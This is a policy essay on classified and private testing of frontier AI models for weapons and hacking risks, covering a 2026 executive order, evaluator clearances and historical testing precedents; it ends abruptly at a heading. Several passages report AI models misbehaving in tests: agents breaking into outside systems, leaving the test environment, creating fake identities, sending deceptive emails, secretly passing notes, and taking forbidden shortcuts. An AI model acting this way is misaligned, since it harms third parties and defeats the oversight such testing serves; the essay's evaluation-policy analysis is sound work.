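Outside evaluators can't check a model's answers against classified findings from old weapons programmes. The United States ran an offensive biological programme until 1969, and some of what its scientists learned about producing and spreading agents presumably remains classified. A university biologist might rate a model's proposed method highly when those scientists had tried it and failed, or, more worryingly, dismiss a method that had worked. Someone with the records would recognise either mistake. Access to the records could therefore change the verdict on an expert-level threshold such as CB-2, but it probably matters much less when testing whether a model helps novices follow published methods.

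Governments also know things about foreign weapons programmes that nobody else does. The news site Forkast reports that US intelligence agencies, in their 2026 threat assessment, warned of novel biological threats from states that maintain offensive weapons programmes. To test whether a model would help one of those states, evaluators need some idea of what the state's scientists can already do.

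Knowledge of terrorists and lone attackers is more widely shared. Gupta and colleagues based their thresholds on how often known past attempts had succeeded, and they cite an academic database of incidents involving non-state groups. Developers can also monitor what their own users ask. Anthropic has published a threat report that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, includes real cases of scientific researchers misusing its models to develop such weapons. But a company can't see a group that uses someone else's model or no model at all, and an academic database can't include a plot that the police broke up in secret.

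The state could use this knowledge without running the trials itself. Romero-Severson and colleagues want each trial to use a task that represents a realistic threat, but a private evaluator has to guess which task does. An official who knows where a real group got stuck could ask Active Site or SecureBio to include a harmless version of that step among a dozen others, without identifying it. The evaluator would publish all the results, and only the official would know which one mattered most.

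The Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to make a biological weapon to test whether a model's instructions work. Like private evaluators, they have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion, which leave some uncertainty.

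## Testing for hacking ability under a secret threshold

Testers have to use harmless substitutes when they measure biological risk, but they can test hacking ability by putting real software on an isolated computer and seeing whether the model can break in. They can score the result without a secret answer key. Until the summer of 2026, CAISI published some of its findings on models and computer security. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified test.

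### CAISI's agreements

By May 2026 CAISI had announced testing agreements with five developers. The first two, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised access to major new models before and after release, but their agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5. NIST reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

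The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, often with reduced safeguards, to test them again afterwards, and to do joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI needs their help because it is part of a standards institute, and most of the government's knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers is in other agencies.

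The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so CAISI already had a way to bring cleared experts and secure machines to a company's model. Classified hacking tests were therefore possible before the order of June 2026, which put different officials in charge of them and attached an official label to the result. NIST's announcement does not show how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations used cleared experts or secure machines, or how many concerned hacking.

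### What the order requires

In May, Trump decided at the last moment not to sign an earlier draft of the order, which would have had companies volunteer their models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, got the period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

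Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on testing, has three clauses.

Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process". The process would measure models' hacking ability and determine the threshold for calling a model a covered frontier model. It covers no other danger, such as biological weapons. The agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the order never mentions CAISI.

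The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with several other officials. This wording is ambiguous. The previous sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold, so read literally, the director sets the threshold. Most commentators think the director instead decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director does both, so it wants outside assessors.

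Clause (b) told the same officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. These partners would use it to better secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days are the period before release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public might wait much longer.

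Clause (c) bars anyone from reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the voluntary review had become a licensing system couldn't sue under clause (c).

### One model's path through the process

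Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They showed it to selected companies but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the August 4 briefing or heard about it, and much of that appeared the same day in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

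Imagine a company with a closed model called Larch, which it hopes to release in two months.

1. The company asks whether Larch is covered. It may ask during development, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. *Not public:* which office to ask.
2. Officials run the classified benchmark on Larch. *Not public:* the tasks, whose computers the model runs on, whether its safeguards are off, and how long the test takes. The 30-day limit applies to covered models, so the order sets no limit on the time it takes to find out whether Larch is one.
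3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the other officials. *Not public:* the threshold. Officials share the assessment with the company "as appropriate".
4. If Larch is covered, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days. The model reportedly sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. *Not public:* what officials do with the model, and what they ask for if they find a problem.
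5. The company and the government choose trusted partners. *Not public:* the partners, the criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify.
6. The company releases Larch to those partners and later, if it wishes, to everyone. Under the order, this is the company's decision.

Asking for nearly finished models makes sense if officials want to test what people will use. But if they find something alarming on day 25, the company must fix it within five days or delay the launch, and a fix that needs more training could take far longer.

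The threshold may also be hard to keep secret from the companies it applies to. A company that learned the verdicts on several of its models could compare them with its own test scores and narrow down where the threshold is. Fewer submissions would reveal less, which is perhaps another reason to discourage early ones.

The Congressional Research Service warns of a different security risk: federal systems would accumulate details of unreleased models and cyber threats, and so become a target. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

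### What the framework covers

The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. It doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". In September, a person familiar with the process told Axios that the definition amounted to telling companies they would know when they were building a covered model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

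The reported definition fits badly with the order, which defines a covered model by a threshold of hacking ability. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its hacking ability, so an open-weight model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework.

Officials have told companies that the framework might cover open-weight models later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*), but for now it explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this excludes the Chinese models that most worry Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models, since it relies on voluntary cooperation (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Some American companies with open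 models worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government seems to have approved them.

Despite the exclusion, the NSA can still download an open-weight model without the developer's permission and run the benchmark on its own machines. But it gets no warning before release, which would be most valuable for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience that the agency wanted access to all the models. His interest went beyond testing the models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, using them to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The official who decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking therefore runs an agency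 that wants to use such models for its own hacking.

This needn't distort the verdict, and people who hack for a living probably write better hacking tests. But the agency gains from early access whether or not the tests make anyone safer, and it might prefer not to disclose some of the flaws a model finds. The order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate repairs, but it doesn't require officials to report flaws found in the classified tests to the clearinghouse.

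### Restrictions outside the framework

The government restricted models before the framework existed. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company took both models offline for everyone. Commerce acted after learning that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. The department eased the controls on June 26 and lifted them from Fable 5 on June 30.

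Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). If the government had a classified reason, neither he nor anyone else outside the government would have known it.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 customers got the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", and it released GPT-5.6 more widely on July 9. Later that month, Google gave the government early access to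 a specialised hacking model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the resulting system "de facto licensing". That is a fair description of what happened in June, when two developers waited for government approval to serve customers. It's harder to say whether the label fits the framework, because only one use of the framework has been reported in any detail.

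That case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2 interview, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the next day, and its launch announcements do not mention the review. Altman's remark leaves open whether the NSA ran its benchmark on Astra, whether the director labelled it a covered frontier model, and whether officials asked for any changes. The government had apparently announced no revision of the framework by early December.

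The releases of two OpenAI models look odd against the company's own published hacking threshold, called Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it, as Fortune (2026) reported, yet the government restricted Sol to about 20 customers. Astra did reach it and went on general release, with only its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group. Astra's stronger safeguards may explain the difference. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, against 59 per cent for Sol. Officials may also have become more comfortable with the process. Outsiders can't tell, because the government hasn't published its reasons in either case.

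### Models that stay inside the company

A developer usually has a better model than the one it sells. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The developers' employees already use them, increasingly to build the next model.

The order may not cover a model with no planned release, because the 30-day access period under clause (b) ends at a planned release. A developer can ask for a verdict on a model "under development", but it doesn't have to, and the framework's preference for nearly finished versions discourages such requests. The June export controls had a similar gap, because they named two models but not their successors. Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently have gone on using a newer, stronger model.

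A model can do harm before the company chooses to release it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to agents evaluating an unreleased model. Those agents had begun leaving each other notes in an internal software repository in May. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late.

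The institute proposes extending the framework to undisclosed models, requiring companies to hand them over, or requiring regular reports on what they can do. Clause (c) probably wouldn't rule out the second option, because requiring companies to show officials a model is different from requiring a licence to release it. But the president would need some other law to impose it.

Under the first two options, a company would have to give access as soon as a model equalled or beat its previous best on the classified benchmark, but the company can't see the benchmark, so it wouldn't know when that happened. Officials would have to test each new version inside the company or accept a public test as a stand-in. CAISI's older agreements may work better, since CAISI has already tested unreleased models.

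### What open tests found

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is public, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On August 7 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, and slowed its development, as its own safety policy required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) has the details. By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives three kinds of evidence:

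- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently, mostly over the summer. Astra did much better than Sol on it. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

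The perfect score on the first test shows little except that the test is now too easy or too familiar. The other two tests are stronger evidence, and anyone can understand them without learning how to attack anything, but OpenAI ran and marked them itself. Announcing the first model at this level brings a company some prestige but also delays and costs, so it's hard to say whether its interests would favor a higher or lower result.

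UK AISI's independent testing is public. In July it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with the filters for hacking turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI said that the actions came from a few connected behaviours and that it didn't fully understand why the models had left the test environment.

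That finding was about the models' behaviour, which a benchmark of hacking ability doesn't necessarily record. It was also useful outside government, including to anyone else planning a similar test. OpenAI used the Hugging Face break-in in much the same way, giving its models the hardest tasks from that hacking test along with tempting but forbidden shortcuts. Sol tried to take the shortcuts in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

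These accidents do support one argument for government testing, that hacking tests need secure surroundings. Irregular, a private evaluation firm, also mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's systems. A classified network with no internet connection would contain a model much better. But anyone can disconnect a computer from the internet, and doing so doesn't make the test questions secret.

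### What a classified test could add

The most persuasive reason for secrecy is that some targets are secret. An agency could build a copy of a military network and test whether a model can break into it. Testers would need clearance, because the copy's design would reveal the original's weak points. However, such a test would measure only a narrow ability. Governments use many of the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so a model that defeats those in an open test is already dangerous to a government.

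Unpatched flaws also have to be kept secret, but usually not for long. OpenAI reported its two discoveries to the software's maintainers, and the details are much less dangerous once the flaws have been fixed and users have updated. Companies and independent researchers handle flaws this way without security clearances. The NSA may know of flaws that it hasn't reported to anyone, and these would make excellent test questions because no model could have learned the answers. But if a commercial model solved one, attackers with a similar model could presumably find the flaw too. The agency would then have a strong reason to get it fixed, and the question would be of little use afterward.

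Keeping a test out of models' training data is a weaker argument for classification, since SecureBio does this by keeping its questions private, and OpenAI wrote new questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that grades models in selected areas on data NIST doesn't share elsewhere.

Whether to keep the threshold itself secret is harder to decide. If the exact threshold were public, a developer might train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn what American officials consider dangerous. But secrecy probably protects very little for the strongest models, because their developers often announce their hacking abilities themselves. It matters more for models near the threshold, whose developers also most need to know where it is. Officials could perhaps describe the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does, and keep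 the tasks and scoring secret.

Foreign intelligence would improve the judgement of how dangerous a model is more than it would improve the test itself, much as it does for biological weapons. A model that matches the best hackers of a large intelligence service gives that service little except speed, but it might make a criminal gang far more capable. Intelligence agencies are best placed to compare a model's abilities with those each group already has, and they could use that comparison to set the threshold.

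A classified test could also provide the independent verdict that OpenAI's own tests lack, though only to people allowed to read it.

### A boundary that moved in four weeks

CAISI announced its three new agreements on May 5, and Trump signed the order on June 2. Over the following months, the main official test of hacking ability became a secret one, and reports said CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

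Supporters of the change can reasonably argue that the models had changed too. Test results were harmless when models could solve only practice puzzles, but a full report on a model that finds unknown flaws in products used by millions of people contains working attacks. On this view, more of the results must be kept secret as models improve, and officials were right to extend the secrecy after Anthropic's warnings about Mythos that spring.

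This justifies protecting the full reports, but the order classifies the whole process. Astra was stronger than any model that existed when Trump signed the order, and OpenAI could still publish a useful account of its abilities without giving away an attack. The May draft, the 30-day limit and the voluntary scheme all came out of bargaining among advisers, and a slightly different outcome would have put the boundary somewhere else. No discovery that the old tests needed state secrets prompted the change of policy.

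Anyone who says that hacking tests belong to a permanent state core therefore has to specify which part they mean. Copies of military networks, unreported flaws and intelligence about foreign hackers will need protection under any president. An executive order made the rest secret, and a later president could reverse that with another. To do the same for nuclear weapon designs, a president would need Congress to change the Atomic Energy Act.

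## Whether private bodies can be cleared to do the work

Company employees hold many of the secrets of the American nuclear weapons programme, although arguments for state testing tend to assume that civil servants hold the state's secrets. According to GAO, about 70,000 contractor employees work at the NNSA's eight sites. So the government can trust private bodies with some of its most sensitive information. It is less clear that this helps with AI testing, because the companies it trusts are not very independent and the experts are scarce.

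### The companies inside the weapons laboratories

The eight sites are "government-owned, contractor-operated". The Energy Department owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a company hires the staff and runs the site under a management and operating contract. Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, operates Los Alamos. Lawrence Livermore National Security, whose partners include the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, operates Livermore. A Honeywell subsidiary, National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, operates Sandia, the third weapons laboratory. *Complex PEPs PERs*, a collection of contractor evaluations from the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, names the operators of other sites, including PanTexas Deterrence at the Pantex warhead plant in Texas.

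The practice is old. According to GAO's *NNSA's Sandia Contract*, the government issued the first contract to manage Sandia in 1949.

The NNSA sets the companies' work, budgets and security rules, keeps officials at each site and grades each company's performance. The grade affects the company's fee, and the NNSA can also replace the company. In October 2017, hoping for better performance, the NNSA sought a new contract for Los Alamos, and GAO reports that the NNSA chose Triad the following June. When Triad took over in November 2018, most of the staff kept the same jobs under the new employer.

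Contractors like these could run a secret test, but they are a poor template for private assurance. Triad's staff work in a government building and follow government instructions, and the company's fee depends on how the government rates its performance, so anyone who distrusts the NNSA's verdict on an AI model has little reason to trust Triad's.

Other private bodies hold secrets on different terms. Amazon's cloud hosted the NNSA's tests of Claude, but a cloud company can store a secret conversation without its staff needing to read it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would use federally funded research and development centers for hacking tests. Staff at these centers do read secrets, and the centers too depend on a government sponsor.

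### What an outside evaluator would need

Suppose a firm with thirty staff tests models for developers and now wants to mark answers to secret questions. It would have to follow the National Industrial Security Program, the government's common rules for contractors that handle classified information. The main steps are:

1. *A sponsor.* The firm can't simply apply. An agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, must state that the firm needs classified information for a particular piece of work.
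2. *A facility clearance.* Officials examine the company, and its senior managers must get personal clearances. Despite the name, this is a judgement about the company. It needs further approval to keep secret documents in its offices.
3. *Freedom from foreign control.* If foreign owners or lenders could influence the firm, it must find a way to block that influence, for instance by putting cleared American directors in charge of the classified work.
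4. *Cleared staff.* Each tester needs a personal clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. Nuclear secrets have their own clearances, called Q and L. The Energy Department issues them, and so does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Authorization*. Q is the higher of the two.
5. *Secure rooms and computers.* Officials must approve both, and the computers have to be powerful enough to run a frontier model.

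A new firm will probably find getting started the hardest part, because it needs a clearance to do classified work and needs classified work to get a clearance. A developer that already had a clearance could perhaps sponsor the firm as a subcontractor, but the company under test would then control its tester's access.

The last step is probably the most expensive, but a firm can largely avoid it by sending cleared staff to a government site and keeping no classified material at its own office. A first pilot would most likely work this way.

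### Permits for nuclear secrets

For nuclear secrets there is a further hurdle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) gives businesses a way to obtain some Restricted Data for their own use. The Energy Department issues the permits, normally for two years, and they cover only the "civil uses of atomic energy". Some categories are much easier to get into than others:

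| Restricted Data | Who can get a permit |
| --- | --- |
| Confidential data on reactors, nuclear materials and chemistry | A business with a potential use for it |
| Secret data on the same subjects | A business that needs it |
| Uranium enrichment | A company able to take part in enrichment or use centrifuges, or a firm supplying services to one |
| Output and costs of the old plutonium plants at Hanford and Savannah River | A company working on a chemical processing plant or similar facility, or a firm supplying services to one |
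| Weapon design, and anything Top Secret | Nobody |

An evaluator could reasonably apply for the Secret data in the second row. Applicants must explain what they will do with the data, and the rules accept "studies or evaluations planned or under way" as a use. The category includes methods of chemical separation, the kind of process that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, so an evaluator could use the data to mark a model's answers on that subject.

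Enrichment is the other main route to bomb material, and it isn't clear that an AI evaluator qualifies for access to enrichment data. An evaluator might qualify by working for an enrichment company, but only if the company used the evaluator's services in the activity its permit covers. The department can also waive requirements where the law allows and the security risk is acceptable.

Even with a permit, the firm's staff would need their own clearances, and the firm would have to pay the department's charges for them. Access to the detailed enrichment data costs $25,000, although firms that only supply services to a permit holder don't pay this fee. Companies with foreign owners cannot get access. The rules set no deadline for deciding an application, and the department can refuse one if it thinks refusal is in the public interest. The department also gives no warranty that the data is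 accurate, which is a standard legal precaution but a drawback for anyone who wants to check a model's answers against it.

No permit covers weapon design. To grade answers on that subject, the firm would need a government contract that gave it access to the classified information, which would make it a smaller contractor much like Triad.

Some businesses hold classified nuclear technology for commercial purposes. Centrus Energy and the American arm of Urenco both use centrifuges to enrich uranium in the United States. Urenco has British, Dutch and German owners, and a 1992 agreement with those three governments helped make its American plant possible. The NRC licenses such plants and clears them under Part 95 of its regulations. These companies show that a private business can protect a dangerous secret while selling to ordinary customers. But they need the secret to make their product,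 and the government wants the fuel. An AI evaluator has no NRC licence, so Part 95 would presumably not help it.

### Who could start now

At least two of the five organisations that CAISI chose for chemical and biological testing are already established in classified government work. Battelle is a partner in Triad, and Deloitte does classified work for several agencies. Both could probably begin far sooner than a firm with no clearance, but both also earn a lot of money from the government.

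Specialist evaluators would find it harder to get cleared. METR and SecureBio are American, but neither appears to have announced a facility clearance. Some of their staff may have personal clearances from earlier jobs. Apollo Research began in London and Irregular in Israel. The permit rules exclude companies organised outside the United States and individuals who are not citizens. Either company could address the first exclusion with an American subsidiary, but its non-citizen staff would still be excluded, and AI evaluators recruit internationally.

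Developers seem to be ahead of their independent testers in getting cleared. OpenAI has researchers with clearances, and Anthropic's team could read the NNSA's list of warning signs. If nothing changes, the companies will know more about the government's concerns than the outsiders who test them.

### What Britain leaves to the state

The UK government's plan for private AI assurance hardly addresses whether private bodies can be cleared for classified testing. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. It promises a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certificates for individual assurers. An £11 million fund will support new testing methods. The government considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods but thought the market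 too immature for either. It also admits that the quality of what these firms sell is unclear.

The roadmap contains nothing about clearances or classified tests. It describes UK AISI's scope as the security risks of advanced AI, not assurance of every product and service built with AI. This divides the work by subject, and the roadmap has little guidance on how a private firm could qualify to do UK AISI's kind of testing.

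The two sides overlap in places. The fund is for risks from "high-capability AI systems", which is close to UK AISI's remit. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade body techUK, reports that UK AISI and the National Physical Laboratory lead the consortium's work on innovation and measurement, while BCS, the computing institute, leads on the profession. Progress on the fund may have been slow. The government had promised to open it in spring 2026, and techUK's *One year on*, which marks the roadmap's first anniversary, still describes it as opening for applications.

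The roadmap's most useful idea for classified work is the secure enclave, a protected computing environment for evaluation that UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted. In principle, an enclave could let an official put secret questions to a company's model without the company seeing the questions or the official taking a copy of the model. Someone with clearance would still have to read the answers.

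British security agencies also buy AI systems from industry. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes a framework in which suppliers explain their systems to the agencies, which can then evaluate them before use. Private companies provide much of the evidence, and the state judges it. As customers, the agencies can refuse to buy, but UK AISI has no such leverage over a developer that is selling to the public.

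### The NSA hands over security products

The United States has moved one kind of security testing from an intelligence agency to private laboratories. In 1983 a computer security centre at the NSA published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The classes ran from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. Manufacturers submitted products, and teams from the government and federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) decided which class each product met.

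*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is an account by someone who had reviewed the criteria before publication. Arguments started almost immediately. The drafters had treated IBM's RACF as an example of a product that would reach class C2, but in 1984 it got only C1. Evaluators asked for design documents that manufacturers didn't think the criteria required. The centre issued formal interpretations of its own rules, and the manufacturers found the process opaque and one-sided. They could at least argue from a published standard, which a developer that fails a secret benchmark can't do.

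The teams were also slow. By Lipner's figures, they completed a total of 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were in the three highest classes, mainly because few customers wanted such secure systems.

In the 1990s the NSA and NIST began to let commercial laboratories do security evaluations at the lower levels of trust. Government Executive's *NIST takes over security evaluation* (1998) reported that NIST would accredit private laboratories, check their results and keep a list of approved products, with the NSA still involved. According to NSA, a laboratory had to let experts inspect its premises and quality controls and pass a test of its skill. TüViT, the Texas arm of a German testing group, was one of the first four approved, although a foreign parent would be a serious obstacle to a facility clearance.

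By 2006 the NSA was managing the checks itself. In the process that GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes, a manufacturer chose one of ten laboratories and negotiated the price of testing. The laboratory tested the product, and the NSA's validators reviewed the results and issued the certificate. Government buyers created the demand, because federal policy required evaluated products in systems that handled classified information.

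The private laboratories greatly increased capacity, and the number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. Evaluations led to an average of two or three fixes per product. But the NSA's validators became the bottleneck. The scheme lost about ten of them in a single year, and each replacement took 12 to 24 months to train. A classified AI scheme that used private testers and an official check could easily have the same bottleneck.

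Nobody knew how well the scheme worked. GAO found that the NSA had not collected figures on flaws and fixes, partly because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the manufacturers. Lipner writes that evaluated products held up no better under attack than other products. In 2014 the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited itself to narrower tests. It still left the work with the private sector, and in the scheme's 25th year the NSA planned to move more testing from government to commercial laboratories.

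The comparison with AI is weakest in three places. The security criteria were public, so a laboratory needed no secrets to apply them. A certificate meant only that a product did what its manufacturer claimed, while a test of a frontier model has to look for abilities that nobody has claimed. Certification was also slow. A survey cited in the British roadmap put the average time at six months to a year, compared with the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

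Still, the NSA divided the work sensibly by giving private laboratories the tests that had a written standard and keeping the final check for itself. Private firms could likewise run any part of the new hacking benchmark that officials published.

### Britain's licensed hackers

Britain's CHECK scheme comes closer to secret work. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, approves private companies to carry out penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The companies' clients include government departments and operators of essential services. Their testers must pass technical assessments and hold security clearances. The client hires the company, reads its report and decides what to fix, while the centre sets the standards and can withdraw its approval.

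CHECK testers learn how to break into government networks, which is highly sensitive information. Cleared private firms could probably also be trusted to test AI models against copies of government networks, at least below the most secret levels.

But a CHECK tester works for the system's owner, who wants to know about its flaws and can repair them. A frontier model belongs to its developer, while the danger falls on everyone else. A full report on how a model breaks into a popular browser could also expose millions of people if it leaked, whereas a stolen CHECK report exposes one organisation. And CHECK testers usually discover secrets themselves without the state having to share any first, as would testers of a model's ordinary hacking skills.

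### Hired attackers at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses protected information about threats to test security at nuclear power plants. Drawing on intelligence from other agencies, it writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The NRC doesn't publish the details. It then tests the guards with a mock attack.

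Under the current procedure, as the NRC describes it, inspectors spend a week at the plant studying its defences and devising a scenario. The attackers work out a detailed plan, which the inspectors approve, and rehearse it. In a later week they attack with laser equipment and blank ammunition, and the inspectors judge whether the guards protected the target.

The mock attackers come from the nuclear industry, the same industry being tested. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its lobby group, manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. Advisers from the military's Special Operations Command help the inspectors oversee the teams.

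The first permanent team caused a scandal because Wackenhut, the security company the institute hired in 2004, also guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. Its attackers would therefore often be testing its own guards. The watchdog group POGO rightly called this a "blatant conflict of interest", though NRC was also right to reply that the company's knowledge of nuclear plants should make its attackers more formidable.

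The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) investigated. The lobby group had made three promises:

- The manager of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive.
- The team would include guards from rival companies.
- Nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

The group could check the last two steps but had to take the chief executive's word for the first. All three were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. The inspector general thought the steps were reasonable and that the NRC's inspectors could probably spot a rigged exercise, but concluded that nobody could guarantee that information would stay within the part of the company meant to have it.

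The NRC had considered creating its own team, which would have needed 40 recruits with special operations or security training. Hiring and training them could have taken up to a year. The Energy Department had also offered to supply attackers, but NRC staff left its written proposal out of the options paper for the commissioners. The department would probably have hired the attackers from a Wackenhut subsidiary, so the government's alternative would also have relied on the same corporate group, although that subsidiary guarded no power plants.

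The industry may have influenced the threat description as well. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that NRC staff dropped certain weapons from a draft after the industry objected to them. Officials said further analysis of the intelligence had changed their minds. GAO thought the process made it look as though they had given in to the industry, but didn't accuse them of doing so. The 2026 AI framework could face the same suspicion, since developers commented on a draft.

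The NRC now plans to hand more of the testing to plant operators. Under an April 2026 decision (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), it will stop leading mock attacks after the current three-year cycle, and its inspectors will instead watch a single exercise that the plant's operator conducts. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will still choose the target but will stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said that without the labels both sides would concentrate on learning.

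That may be right, but removing the label also removes the clearest sign of failure. The NRC's own background paper reported that the agency's exercises still revealed weaknesses that inspectors couldn't find in a plant's documents. The industry had lobbied in 2025 to end the NRC-led mock attacks.

The plants are the closest of these precedents to AI testing, because the state supplied protected information about threats and private staff carried out the test. But the two differ in three ways. Much of the protected information about plant security is "safeguards information", a sensitive but unclassified category that is easier to work with than Restricted Data. An inspector can also see whether mock attackers reach their target, while someone observing a test of an AI model for nuclear weapons risks sees only text. And the NRC licenses the plants and can order changes, while the NSA's label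 doesn't block a model's release.

### Too few experts

Clearances would give private experts access to secrets but wouldn't increase the number of experts. Very few people outside the weapons laboratories have designed a nuclear weapon, so a private evaluator would have to recruit from the laboratories' current or retired staff. The laboratories already struggle to hire. *GAO* (Los Alamos Study Group, 2022) quotes the NNSA as saying that Triad had "already depleted the local talent pool". That remark concerned the workforce as a whole, but weapon designers can hardly be easier to find.

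If a new firm hired three designers from Los Alamos to check the NNSA's work on AI, the country would have a second opinion but no more expertise. That opinion might not be very independent, because the designers would have learned from the same colleagues and records. Hiring retired designers part-time would at least avoid taking staff from the laboratories.

The objection is much weaker for hacking, where companies employ many skilled people, and for most biology. The shortage of skilled people is therefore worst in the subject where the state also controls the secrets most tightly.

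### One customer

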